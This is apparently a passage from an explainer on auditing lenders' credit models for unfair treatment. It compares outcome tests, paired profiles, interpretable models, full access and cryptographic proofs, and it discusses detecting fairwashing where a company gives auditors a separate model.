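| Outcomes by group | Real decisions and each person's group | Whether groups receive different decisions | Why they differ |
| Paired profiles | Permission to submit invented cases | That a sensitive attribute changed a decision | Effects of correlated features |
| Interpretable model | Its rules, and evidence that the lender uses them | How it reaches every decision | Whether a permitted feature stands in for a forbidden one |
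| Full access | Model, code and data | Whether the lender followed the stated method | Which reasonable explanation is best |
| Cryptographic proof | A commitment, and a proof with each letter | That the agreed program explained the committed model | Whether the lender trained the model to mislead |

Outcome tests are the most direct way to find unequal treatment, but they only work if the auditor sees real decisions. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) consider a company that gives auditors a separate interface, connected to a fairer model than the one it uses for customers. They prove that an auditor with no other source of information cannot detect any deception that meets the fairness threshold, because the company controls every answer the auditor sees.

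The auditor therefore needs a second source that the company doesn't control, such as decision letters collected from applicants. This source doesn't have to be perfectly accurate. In an experiment on the Adult Income data, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues guessed people's gender from their names with 94.2% accuracy, and detected the manipulation 70% of the time using 127 cross-checks out of 750 queries. Wrong guesses would produce about seven mismatches in 127 even if the company were honest, so the auditor has to look for more mismatches than that error rate explains. The company must have no part in estimating the error rate, or it could pass off its manipulation as ordinary error.

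Lenders could avoid post-hoc explanations by using a model that people can read. In a 2019 paper, Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. If a lender published the weights of a logistic regression, applicants could recalculate their scores and check them against the decisions. Lenders may object that competitors could copy the model and applicants could learn which information to misstate.

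Simpler models have lost little accuracy in tests on credit data. On German Credit, Bordt and colleagues' tree ensemble was 76% accurate and their logistic regression 74%. The dataset is so small that this gap could easily be chance, and approving every applicant would be right 70% of the time. Evite and colleagues also cite research in finance that found a low "cost of explainability" for some interpretable models. But a small improvement can be worth a lot to a large lender. One of Evite and colleagues' interviewees described a black-box credit model that enlarged a bank's credit card customer base by 40%. That model also used new kinds of data, such as how often customers logged in to the bank's app, so the case doesn't show how much a simpler model would have lost.

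Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research that had tested this when the two sides have opposing interests. The earlier loan model, in which a redundant tax entry made the effect of sex look negligible, gives some reason for caution, because a reader could miss the same trick in a model with many overlapping features.

Full access lets examiners run the widest range of tests. They can check whether the explanation program works as described, retrain the model with other settings, and test it on their own data. But Bordt and colleagues warn that examining a system built by a large team could take more staff and money than an examiner has. Examiners would also find it hard to object to a design just because it produces convenient explanations. But they could ask for the models the lender rejected and check whether the chosen one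 predicted defaults more accurately or only made the lender look good.
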